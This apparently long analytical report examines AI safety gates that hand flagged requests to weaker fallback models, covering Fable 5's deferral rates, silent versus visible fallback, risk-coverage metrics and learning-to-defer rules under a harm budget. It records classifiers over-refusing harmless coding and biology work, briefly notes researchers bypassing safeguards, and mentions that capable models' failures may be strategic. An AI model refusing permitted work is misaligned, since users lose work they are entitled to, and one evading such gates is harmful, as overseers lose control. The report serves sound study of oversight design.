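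These figures also don't fit the reported refusal rate of 35%. Fable 5's overall pass rate was 22.0%, and a weighted average of 22.8% and 17.6% equals that only if about 15% of tasks involved a switch. At 35%, the overall pass rate would be 21.0%. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages measure different things. For example, one may include every task with a refusal and the other only some of those tasks.

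### Silent and visible fallback

The safeguard on language-model development originally worked without telling the user. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective on these requests instead of handing them to another model. It could do this by, for instance, altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Counting model switches would have given a deferral rate of zero for these requests, even though users were getting worse work.

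Anthropic abandoned this approach within two days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, it called the invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It then revised the system card to match. Anthropic had originally reasoned that a visible safeguard would take longer to develop because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false positives, so a low deferral rate was part of the case for hiding the safeguard.

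The review that gave the 0.03% figure argues that the figure is a poor measure of lost usefulness. If users know that the model may be quietly holding back, many more will suspect it than are affected, and any odd answer about machine learning will look like sabotage. On this view, a visible safeguard that fired ten times as often would do less damage, because the worst outcome would be an answer from Opus 4.8. Nobody seems to have measured the loss from suspicion, but the argument is plausible, and that loss would extend to requests the hidden safeguard never touched.

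Something similar happened with OpenAI's Codex. On 12 February 2026, a paying user who had noticed slower and different answers turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was responding (*Ask HN*, 2026, a Hacker News post). One user's log is weak evidence, but in a notice in the thread, OpenAI said it planned to tell users about rerouting, which implies that it wasn't yet doing so consistently. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), users did see a notice by the end of April. The whole flagged request still went to GPT-5.2.

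Silent switching also distorts the measurements. A user who doesn't know about the switch will blame the capable model for the fallback's mistakes, and an evaluator may credit one model with the other's score. Even a visible switch can be easy to miss in automated tests. Claude Code recorded it as a separate event in the log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced the answer.

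### How the rate moved after launch

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch because of a US export-control order, which followed a report that researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no new overall rate.

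Mercor, a company that runs benchmarks of professional work, reported in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a software-engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June, while its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the new classifier removed about half of Fable 5's lead. If Fable 5's lead on the deferred tasks had been the same as its average lead across the benchmark, the classifier would have had to defer roughly half of the benchmark to lower the score this much.

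The same change looked far worse on another benchmark, BridgeBench. Rentier Digital's *Claude premium model skips coding requests*, a blog post and so a weaker source, reports that the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Opus 4.8 received 9 of the 12 debugging tasks, and the benchmark scored each as zero. Real users would have received Opus 4.8's attempts, which presumably had some value.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards. In August it announced a cut of about 85% in biology fallbacks, a figure that came from its own testing and covered all its products together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists molecular design among the subjects still blocked and names the newer Opus 5 as the fallback. In September Anthropic gave the same 85% figure for a narrower measure, the drop in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Flags on those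 questions could fall that much while professional biologists saw little change. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 still refused many biological queries, including harmless ones.

The reductions differed by product as well as by subject. For cybersecurity, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do, so the gate did not become 60% more accurate. The biology update also reached Anthropic's own apps and platform before the cloud services that resell the model, so for a time the deferral rate depended on where a customer had bought access.

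A percentage cut is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If biology accounted for a fifth of all fallbacks, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the total by only 17%.

By November 2026 the current model was Fable 5.2. Anthropic says on the model's page that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to less capable models, but gives no rate. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Anthropic has upgraded the capable model twice since then, so each cybersecurity deferral probably loses more usefulness than it did at launch, even if the deferral rate has fallen.

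The newer Opus models now defer some requests too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and blocks suspected distillation. Anthropic's published scores for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 include the effects of these safeguards. The 3.6-point gap on FrontierCode 2.0 is therefore between two systems that each defer some work. Requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers flag go to an older model than Opus 5.5.

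## What does a risk-coverage curve show, and what does it leave out?

A live service usually runs at one threshold, so outsiders see a single deferral rate and a single level of harm. The risk-coverage curve, a standard tool in research on models that may decline to answer, shows every threshold at once. It plots the failure rate among the cases a model handles against the share of cases it handles. The curve shows how well a gate separates dangerous cases from safe ones, but it doesn't show how much usefulness is lost by deferring.

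### From the reject option to selective prediction

The idea comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a machine that may reject a character instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that, under this rule, the designer sets penalties for errors and rejections, and the machine rejects a character whenever answering has the higher expected penalty. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a rejection, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

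Chow also found that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. Suppose the machine rejects characters whose chance of error is above a threshold. If the designer raises that threshold from 10% to 11% and the machine then accepts another 2% of all characters, each newly accepted character has a 10–11% chance of being wrong, so the error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without anyone checking an answer. An operator could calculate harm from a safety gate's deferral rates in the same way only if the gate's scores were true probabilities of failure. A gate that only ranks cases by apparent danger doesn't provide those probabilities.

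*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave the field its current vocabulary. It defines a selective classifier as a model that answers plus a function that decides whether to accept each answer, an arrangement generally called selective prediction. If the correct rule is one of a finite list, the model can avoid all errors by answering only when every rule that fits its training data agrees, and with enough data it will still answer most cases. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, the paper gives a distribution of cases on which any method that guarantees zero errors has to reject everything, so very low risk can require very low coverage.

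An operator can state the goal by setting a penalty for each rejection, by capping the risk and accepting as many cases as possible, or by fixing a minimum coverage and minimizing the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is best for all three goals. It accepts every case whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects every case above it, and accepts cases exactly on the threshold with a set probability. The goal determines only where the threshold goes, so the quality of a gate depends on how well it orders cases by expected loss.

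### Drawing the curve

To draw a curve for a safety gate, an evaluator runs the capable model on a set of test cases and records which ones end in harm. The gate scores the risk of each case. The evaluator sorts the cases from least to most risky and calculates the failure rate with only the least risky case accepted, then with the two least risky, and so on until the system accepts everything. Each step adds one point to the curve, and the last point is the failure rate of the capable model acting alone.

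Suppose the gate ranks ten cases, and the third and ninth are failures. The risk is zero when the system accepts one or two cases, jumps to 33% at three, falls gradually to 12.5% at eight and ends at 20%. The low-coverage end of a curve is often erratic because a single failure changes the risk sharply when the system has accepted only a few cases.

### Two ways to count the failures that get through

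There are two common measures of risk:

*selective risk = failures among accepted cases ÷ accepted cases*

*generalized risk = failures among accepted cases ÷ all cases*

Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage, so generalized risk and selective risk can rank gates in opposite orders. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are harmful if the capable model handles them.

| System | Cases deferred | Harmful cases let through | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
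|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 20 | 2.00% | 2.0% |
| Gate 1 | 100 | 10 | 1.11% | 1.0% |
| Gate 2 | 500 | 8 | 1.60% | 0.8% |
| Random deferral (average) | 500 | 10 | 2.00% | 1.0% |

Gate 1 has the lower selective risk, and Gate 2 has the lower generalized risk. Selective risk is the right measure for a user who wants to know how likely an approved action is to do harm, while generalized risk is right for an operator responsible for the total harm the capable model does across all the service's work.

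Generalized risk can make a poor gate look good, because it never rises when a system defers more. Deferring a random half of the cases cuts it from 2% to 1%, and Gate 1 achieves the same cut with a fifth as many deferrals. Selective risk stays at 2% under random deferral, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of chemical identification, uses this flat line as its baseline. Gate 2 is hardly better than random, since a random choice of 500 cases would let through eight or fewer harmful ones about a quarter of the time. Selective risk can also make a gate look better than it is. A gate that accepts only one very safe case has a selective risk of zero, so selective risk, like generalized risk, means little without the coverage.

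Developers may instead publish the share of harmless actions a gate blocks and the share of dangerous actions it misses, as Anthropic did for its coding gate. To turn these into a point on a risk-coverage curve, an evaluator also needs to know how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the first stage of Anthropic's gate alone would defer about 8.6% of actions and let through 66 dangerous ones per million actions. Both stages together would defer about 0.5% and let through 170 per million. If only one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the number of dangerous actions let through would be a hundred times lower in each case, and the deferral rates would hardly change.

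### The dispute over averaging the curve

Researchers who compare many scoring methods want one number for each, so they average selective risk over all levels of coverage. The usual measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), from *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018). It is 16.4% in the ten-case example. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

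Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC is a bad summary and propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the average generalized risk. In the ten-case example it is 10%. They set five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It reflects both how often the model fails and how well the scores rank the failures.
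- It improves whenever either of those improves and the other stays the same.
- Its assessment of ranking has a plain meaning, based on how far the order is from a perfect one.
- It works with any kind of confidence score.
- It works with any measure of error, not only right or wrong.

They find that AUGRC meets all five requirements. AURC fails on consistency and plain meaning, and they construct an example in which AURC improves even though the model becomes less accurate and its scores get worse at ranking failures.

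This happens because AURC heavily weights failures that the score rates as very safe. If the case ranked safest is a failure, it makes up 100% of the accepted cases when the system accepts one, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight, which is −ln(1 − G) for a failure that the score rates as safer than a share G of all cases. Among 1,000 cases, a failure ranked safest counts about 11 times as much as one ranked in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

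Traub and colleagues found that this matters on real data when they compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six. The rankings were stable when the test data was resampled, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance. On one dataset, AURC ranked a method above another that was both more accurate and better at ranking failures. The better method had 446 failures, and a few that it had rated very safe were enough to reverse the order. The images behind those few failures were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

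AUGRC already gives the most weight to harmful actions that the gate rates as perfectly safe, which get through at almost any threshold. AURC gives these failures even more weight, which one could defend for safety work. But the extra weight comes from thresholds at which the system accepts only a handful of cases, and nobody would run a service at those thresholds.

Later papers have mostly kept using AURC without answering the criticism. Zhou and colleagues describe the objection but don't contest it. They show that AURC is a failure rate that counts some failures more than others, and that estimates from small samples are biased but converge as the sample grows. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls AURC a popular summary.

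AUGRC has a limitation of its own. Traub and colleagues express it through the model's accuracy and AUROC, the probability that a random success gets a safer score than a random failure:

*AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²*

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of prediction for rare diseases, points out that if two scores apply to the same model's output, the accuracy is the same for both. AUGRC then always ranks them in the same order as AUROC, so it can't serve as an independent check. AUGRC therefore adds little when an operator is choosing between two gates for one capable model. It is more useful when the models differ too.

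### How far a gate is from perfect ordering

A perfect gate would rank every harmful case last. In the 1,000-case example, it could reach zero risk by deferring only the 20 harmful cases. Gate 1 defers 100 cases and still lets ten harmful ones through. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study this gap between real and perfect ordering at each level of coverage and trace it to five sources.

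The gap has five sources. First, some outcomes can't be predicted from the information available to the system. For example, a gate may have no way to determine whether a failed deployment check found a real fault or was itself faulty. Second, the model may be too limited to learn the right answer. Third, the score may rank some failures as safer than successes. Fourth, a finite test set adds random error to the measured gap. Fifth, there are practical problems, such as imperfect training and live cases that differ from the test cases. The sum of the five is an upper limit on the gap, and they can interact. For instance, a larger model may improve both the answers and their ranking.

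Their most useful result for operators is that calibration, which adjusts scores to match observed failure rates, doesn't change the gap if it keeps the cases in the same order. The system still accepts the same cases at any given coverage. In tests on an image dataset, a standard calibration method (temperature scaling) made the scores much more accurate as probabilities but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, reduced the gap most. Calibrating a gate may therefore help an operator predict the harm at each threshold, as in Chow's calculation, but it won't catch much more harm for the same number of deferrals.

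The gap also grew when live conditions differed from training conditions. It widened as Rabanser and Papernot corrupted images more heavily, and a cancer-detection model had a similar problem on data from a different hospital. A safety gate will probably do worse on new kinds of work than its test curve suggests. However, most of their evidence comes from synthetic data and images, and their analysis treats every failure as equally bad. It would need extending to handle a scale on which leaking source code is worse than deleting a scratch file.

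### Comparing systems at the same coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why systems with different coverage are hard to compare. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model gets 0.05% wrong and just under 5% right, while the second gets 8% wrong and 72% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to decline, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

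Their solution is to compare systems' selective risk at the same coverage. Selective and generalized risk then always rank the systems in the same order, because each measure divides by the same number of cases for every system.

Comparing Gate 1 and Gate 2 at the same deferral rate resolves the earlier question of which is better. Suppose the operator tightens Gate 1 until it defers 500 cases, as Gate 2 does. Even if Gate 1's scores were no better than random among the 900 cases it had accepted, the number of harmful cases it lets through would fall from 10 to about 5.6 on average, compared with eight for Gate 2. So Gate 1 is very likely the better gate, and Gate 2 has the lower generalized risk only because it originally deferred five times as often.

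Zhang and colleagues used the method to compare language models trained to say "I don't know" with ordinary models paired with a separate confidence score that filters their answers. A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, so they adjusted the filter's threshold to match it. They then split any difference in risk into a part due to how well the model answers and a part due to how well it picks the answers to withhold.

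The two approaches were almost equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. With TruthRL, a leading method for training models to abstain, the original model had got 84.3% of the declined questions wrong. With the best filter in this comparison, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL had lower risk because it also improved the answers themselves. Training models only for accuracy and then adding a filter gave an average risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, although the risk was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The researchers tested three fairly small models on factual questions, so the result may not hold for large models or for agents.

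The same confusion could arise with safety gates. One company's system may do less harm than another's because its capable model is safer, even if its gate is worse. A fair comparison tests both gates with the same capable model, on the same tasks and at the same coverage. An outsider usually can't change a live service's threshold, but could set a rival gate to defer as often as the service does and compare the two at that rate.

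### When many cases have the same score

Some gates give only a few distinct scores, such as whole numbers from 0 to 10, so many cases tie. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 600 score below 3, including two harmful ones, and 300 score exactly 3, including six harmful ones. To plot the risk at 75% coverage, an evaluator has to accept 150 of the 300 tied cases. If the evaluator takes them in file order, the selective risk is 0.27% when the file lists the harmless ones first and 1.07% when it lists the harmful ones first.

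*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) warns that sorting ties by correctness makes a system look better than it is. It uses the average over all random orders instead, as does *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification. If the system has already accepted *t* cases with *a* failures, and takes *j* cases from a tied group of *g* cases with *b* failures, the expected selective risk is:

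*(a + j × b ÷ g) ÷ (t + j)*

In the example this gives 5 ÷ 750, or 0.67%. But a live gate with a fixed threshold can't run at 75% coverage here. It has to accept either 600 or 900 cases, unless it decides tied cases at random. Some calibration methods create ties by grouping similar scores, and Rabanser and Papernot advise against them for this reason.

Even without ties, an operator may not get the coverage shown on a curve. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* distinguishes ranking a finished batch of cases, where the evaluator can accept exactly 90%, from fixing a threshold in advance, where the share of new cases the system accepts can change.

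### Thresholds nobody would use and cases with no outcome

An operator who never defers more than 5% of cases uses only a twentieth of the curve, but an area measure gives every part of it equal weight. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 cases are harmful. A sharp gate ranks 15 of them as the most dangerous cases and the other five as the safest. A vague gate spreads all 20 evenly among the 300 cases it finds most suspicious. If each gate defers 50 cases, the sharp one lets through five harmful cases and the vague one about 17. Yet the vague gate has the better AUGRC (0.30% against 0.51%) and a far better AURC (0.3% against 3.1%). It lets through fewer harmful cases than the sharp gate only if the operator defers more than 22.5% of cases.

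*One Score, Two Decisions* found a reversal like this in real data, where one score did better over the whole curve and another did 8.2 points better at the chosen threshold, although neither difference was statistically clear. A simple remedy is to report risk at a few realistic coverage levels, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does at 80% and 90%. Traub and colleagues suggest instead calculating AUGRC over only the relevant range. Either is more informative for an operator who already knows roughly how much deferral is acceptable.

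A more basic problem is that the curve leaves out what happens to deferred cases. That makes sense for a character-recognition machine that leaves rejected characters to somebody else, but a deferring AI system still has to do the task. The earlier systems each deferred 100 of 1,000 tasks and lost 5, 30 or 60 solved tasks. If they let through equal numbers of harmful actions, they would all be at the same point on a risk-coverage plot.

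The curve also leaves out any harm the fallback does. If the fallback did harm on 1% of the tasks it received, Gate 1's total would rise from 10 harmful cases to 11 and Gate 2's from 8 to 13. Gate 2 results in fewer harmful cases only if the fallback does harm on less than 0.5% of the tasks it receives.

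## What does learning to defer add?

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, researchers train systems to choose, case by case, between a model's answer and someone else's. They account for how well the fallback handles the cases it receives, which a risk-coverage curve leaves out. The best way to choose is to compare the two answers, and adding a limit on harm turns that comparison into a rule for safety gates.

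### From rejecting a case to handing it over

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer with the example of a model that detects skin cancer and can pass patients to a doctor. If the model is unreliable on melanomas that lack pigment, a standard reject option would pass those patients on. But if the doctor is even less accurate on these melanomas, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should pass patients on even when it is fairly confident.

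Madras and colleagues therefore measure the loss of the whole system, whoever gives the final answer:

*system loss = average over all cases of the model's loss (if the system keeps the case) or the fallback's loss (if it defers)*

If each unsolved task counts as a loss of 1, the three systems that each deferred 100 of 1,000 tasks have system losses of 20.5%, 23% and 26%, compared with 20% for the capable model alone. The usefulness cost is the excess over 20%, so with a fixed capable model, the gate with the lowest system loss also has the lowest usefulness cost.

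Chow's character reader is a special case of learning to defer in which every rejection carries the same penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach and theirs coincide if the fallback's loss is the same on every case. A refusal meets this condition because it never solves the task. Safety needs a separate term in the loss because refusing never helps a system that only minimizes unsolved tasks.

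*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) extended the system loss to problems with many possible answers and to other penalties, such as one for using the fallback's time.

### Why the system loss is hard to train on

Neural networks learn through small adjustments that each reduce the loss a little. The system loss counts whole mistakes, so most small adjustments don't change it. Raising the right answer's score has no effect until it passes the highest competing score, when the loss changes abruptly. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same decisions.

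Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. To sort images into ten classes, the network gets eleven outputs, and the eleventh means "defer". Training always rewards a high probability for the right class. If the fallback got that image right, training also rewards a high probability for deferring:

*surrogate loss = −log(probability of the right class) − log(probability of deferring), with the second term only if the fallback is right*

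Suppose that, on some kind of image, the most likely class is right 60% of the time and the fallback is right 80% of the time. The surrogate loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or 33%, and deferral 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or 44%. Deferral has the highest probability, so the system correctly defers.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by crowdworkers. They simulated a human fallback by drawing one crowdworker's label for each photograph. These labels were right about 95.2% of the time. The comparison method trained one network to classify the images and another to predict whether the person would be right, then deferred to the person when the second network's confidence was higher. The accuracy on deferred images shown below is calculated from the other figures.

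| Training method | Images deferred | Accuracy on kept images | Accuracy on deferred images | Accuracy of whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate for the system loss | 48.3% | 99.2% | about 93% | 96.3% |
| Separate confidence scores | 20.5% | 96.1% | about 91% | 95.1% |

The better system deferred more than twice as many images as the other and made about a quarter fewer mistakes, so anyone choosing the lower deferral rate would have picked the worse system. This ranking assumes that people's time is free. The better system used about 23 extra human labels for each mistake it avoided, so the other system would be the better choice if labels were expensive enough.

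Both methods compare the model with the fallback, so the comparison alone doesn't explain the difference. Mozannar and Sontag attribute their method's advantage partly to joint training, which lets the classifier focus on cases the fallback tends to get wrong. Their method also needs less data. In a related test with only 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the comparison method.

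A ten-class version of the loss that Madras and colleagues used did badly in the related test because the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the fallback's stayed the same, so keeping every case gave a lower loss than deferring.

### What the consistency proofs guarantee

A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, but the basic guarantee assumes a model that can represent any function. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Mozannar and others that, with linear models, the earlier consistent losses can miss a good classifier and deferral rule even when a pair with zero errors exists.

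The 2023 researchers proposed a loss that avoids this problem but could not determine whether it was also consistent in the basic sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that it is.

They also proved bounds for training that stops short of the minimum. For one of their losses, if the model is flexible enough and the surrogate is *t* above its minimum, the system loss is at most √(2*t*) above its own minimum. With *t* = 0.02, the system could still make 20 percentage points more mistakes than the best possible one. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point would take *t* = 0.00005. The proofs show that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the system loss when the model is flexible enough, but the bounds are too loose to predict how close a real system will get.

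Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantees to systems with several fallbacks, and to systems where the models are already trained and only the gate is trained. The second extension applies to most operators of language models, since they can't retrain the capable model for every new fallback. With more than two models, one of the guarantees requires that at most one of them is right on each case, which is rarely true. A system with a capable model and a single fallback doesn't need that assumption.

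One test of joint training used photographs of house numbers and two simulated fallbacks. Training with a new loss function gave a system accuracy of 96.1%, with 73% of the images deferred. An older loss function gave 95.8%, with 21% deferred. So two systems can have almost the same accuracy but very different deferral rates.

Training with a consistent loss can still produce a poor system. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) gave image classifiers 8, 16 or 32 simulated fallbacks that largely duplicated one another. Adding an exact copy of a fallback doesn't change the best decision, yet with one consistent loss, system accuracy fell from 86.0% with 8 fallbacks to 78.3% with 32. The 2025 loss gave 70.3% accuracy at all three sizes, while a classifier that never deferred scored about 91%. Their own method, which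 separately estimates each fallback's chance of being right, scored about 92%.

The ranking may depend on the setup, because Montreuil and colleagues were comparing rival methods with their own, and Mao and colleagues got good results from the 2025 loss with different fallbacks. But the drop is large enough that a consistency proof is no substitute for testing the trained gate.

### The best rule compares both options

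Mozannar and Sontag also show that the best possible rule is to defer exactly when the fallback is at least as likely to be right as the model. If there are several fallbacks, the system should compare the model with whichever fallback is most likely to be right on that case.

A gate that uses only information about the capable model can't follow the comparative rule, however well it predicts failures. Suppose the capable model solves 50% of one kind of task and the fallback solves 10%, while on a second kind the capable model solves 90% and the fallback solves 92%. A gate that defers the tasks the capable model is most likely to fail starts with the first kind and loses an average of 0.4 solved tasks per deferral. The comparative rule defers only the second kind and gains an average of 0.02 per deferral.

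Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, apply the comparison to language models. In their setting, a weak model answers first and the system can send a limited share of tasks to a strong one. They prove that the system should send the tasks where the strong model most increases the chance of a correct answer.

Measuring this gain normally requires knowing the right answers. Noorani and colleagues instead estimate it from how often the models disagree:

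*estimated gain = chance that the strong model disagrees with the weak model's answer − chance that two answers from the strong model disagree with each other*

Suppose the strong model gives one answer 90% of the time and the weak model's answer the other 10%. Its answer then differs from the weak model's 90% of the time, while two of its own answers differ from each other 18% of the time, so the estimated gain is 72 points. If the strong model instead spreads its answers evenly over ten options, including the weak model's, both chances are 90% and the estimated gain is zero, because the strong model is only guessing. A predictor trained in advance on sample answers estimates these chances, so the system can decide whether to defer without running the strong model.

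On a set of maths problems, the weak model alone solved 38.0%. The system solved 51.3% when it handed off the 20% of problems with the highest estimated gain. It solved only 46.0% when it chose the 20% using a predictor of the weak model's mistakes, even though that predictor was trained using the correct answers. With perfect knowledge of the gain, it would have solved 57.8%. Estimated gain beat the mistake predictor by less in other tests, by about 3 points when the system handed off half of the maths problems and about 2 points when it handed off 20% of a coding benchmark.

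A safety gate sends tasks in the opposite direction, from the stronger model to the weaker one, but the same comparison applies. Deferral loses little where the two models would do the same thing, and comparing their outputs could help find those tasks without anyone grading the work. The method treats the stronger model's answers as correct. That may be good enough for estimating usefulness, but it can't be used to estimate harm, because the reason for having a gate is that nobody fully trusts the stronger model.

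### Adding a harm budget

The comparative rule is based only on how well each option does the task. To include safety, an operator can set a harm budget, the highest harm rate that the people responsible will accept, and then keep as much usefulness as possible within it.

Each task then has two relevant quantities. The harm avoided is the expected harm if the capable model handles the task minus the expected harm if the fallback does. The usefulness lost is the gap between the two models on that task. Suppose the operator puts a price λ (lambda) on each unit of harm, measured in units of usefulness. Deferring a task is worth λ times the harm avoided, so the rule is:

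*defer a task if λ × harm avoided > usefulness lost*

When λ is set so that this rule avoids exactly as much harm as the budget requires, no other rule can meet the budget and lose less usefulness. The rule defers every task for which λ × harm avoided minus usefulness lost is positive, so it maximizes the total of that difference. Another selection of tasks that met the budget would avoid at least as much harm, so if it also lost less usefulness, its total would be higher, which is impossible.

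In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) study such limits more generally, including caps on particular errors and on how often a system may call on a person. They build on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the way to detect as many true cases as possible at a given rate of false alarms is to flag those with the highest ratio between the probability of the evidence if the case is true and its probability if the case is false. Similarly, if every deferral loses some usefulness, an operator can rank tasks by harm avoided per unit of usefulness lost and defer from the top of the list until harm is within the budget. The paper's experiments test fairness limits on two tabular datasets, so they don't show how well this rule would work in a safety gate.

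Suppose λ is 10, and that usefulness is the chance of solving the task.

| Task | Harm avoided | λ × harm avoided | Usefulness lost | Decision | λ at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 0.20 | 0.60 | Keep | 30 |
| Q | 1% | 0.10 | 0.05 | Defer | 5 |

A gate that ranks tasks by suspicion alone would defer P first, because P is twice as dangerous, but the rule defers only Q. Deferring 100 tasks like P would prevent two harmful incidents on average and lose 60 solved tasks. Deferring 200 tasks like Q would prevent the same number of incidents and lose only 10 solved tasks, despite deferring twice as often.

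Ranking by suspicion gives the same order as the rule if every deferral loses the same amount of usefulness and the fallback does no harm. The more this loss varies between tasks, the more usefulness the operator wastes by ignoring it.

λ is the exchange rate between usefulness and harm at the operating point. If it is 10, the operator will give up as many as ten solved tasks to prevent one harmful incident. An operator who has set only a budget can estimate λ by tightening the gate slightly. If deferring ten more tasks in every 1,000 loses two solved tasks and prevents 0.2 incidents, λ is about 10. A stricter budget normally means a higher λ, because the operator has already made the deferrals that avoid the most harm for the least usefulness.

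Comparing λ between products can also reveal waste. Suppose a company's coding service has a λ of 40 and its customer-support service has a λ of 4. The company could loosen the coding gate enough to allow one more incident and tighten the support gate enough to prevent one. Total harm would stay the same, and the company would solve 40 more coding tasks and 4 fewer support tasks. This assumes that a solved task is worth the same in both services and that the incidents are equally serious.

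Sometimes the rule has to treat identical tasks differently to meet a budget exactly. Suppose deferral has to avoid an average of 1.5 percentage points of harm for each pair of tasks P and Q. Deferring only Q avoids too little. A gate that always treats the same task the same way does best by deferring P and keeping Q, which loses 0.60. Deferring Q every time and P a random quarter of the time avoids exactly 1.5 points and loses only 0.20. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without random choices can be computationally intractable, even when the only limit is on how many cases go to a person. In a service with thousands of different tasks, random choices matter less because no single task has much effect on the total.

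### What the rule assumes

The proof adds up harm and usefulness task by task, so it holds only if deferring one task doesn't change the results of another. This is often false for agents, because when a gate defers one step of a long task, the fallback's work may change what every later step needs to do. An operator can partly avoid this by treating the whole task as one case.

The operator also needs good estimates of harm. In the example, the rule would keep Q if deferring it actually avoided less than a 0.5% chance of harm, and would defer P if deferring it avoided more than a 6% chance. Probabilities this small are difficult to estimate, especially if a capable model's failures are strategic rather than random. The operator also has to estimate the lost usefulness, because a live system normally runs only one of the two models on each task.

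Finally, the rule assumes a fixed fallback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that the standard setup has a fixed pool of fallbacks, and Montreuil and colleagues list the assumption that fallbacks are always available as a limitation of their own work. Live services change fallbacks, as Anthropic did when it moved flagged biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. A better fallback reduces the usefulness lost by deferring, so the best threshold changes even if the capable model and the budget stay the same.

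### When reviewers are scarce

Human fallbacks have limited capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person receives in each batch, such as a working day, because a monthly average can hide overload. If a team can review 50 cases a day and a gate sends it 100 on Monday and none on Tuesday, the average is still 50 a day, but half of Monday's cases have to wait.

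*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), a study of content moderation, includes waiting in the decision to defer. Its rule weighs the expected loss from relying on the AI's judgement of a post against the extra congestion from sending it to human reviewers.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, derive a similar rule for language models. Their system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it returns, each review, and every question waiting in the queue. It should defer only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the full penalty for one more review, including the delay to later questions. That delay can be large when the queue is long. If reviewers finish at most one question per period and no new questions arrive, adding a tenth question to the queue adds ten times the waiting penalty of adding the first.

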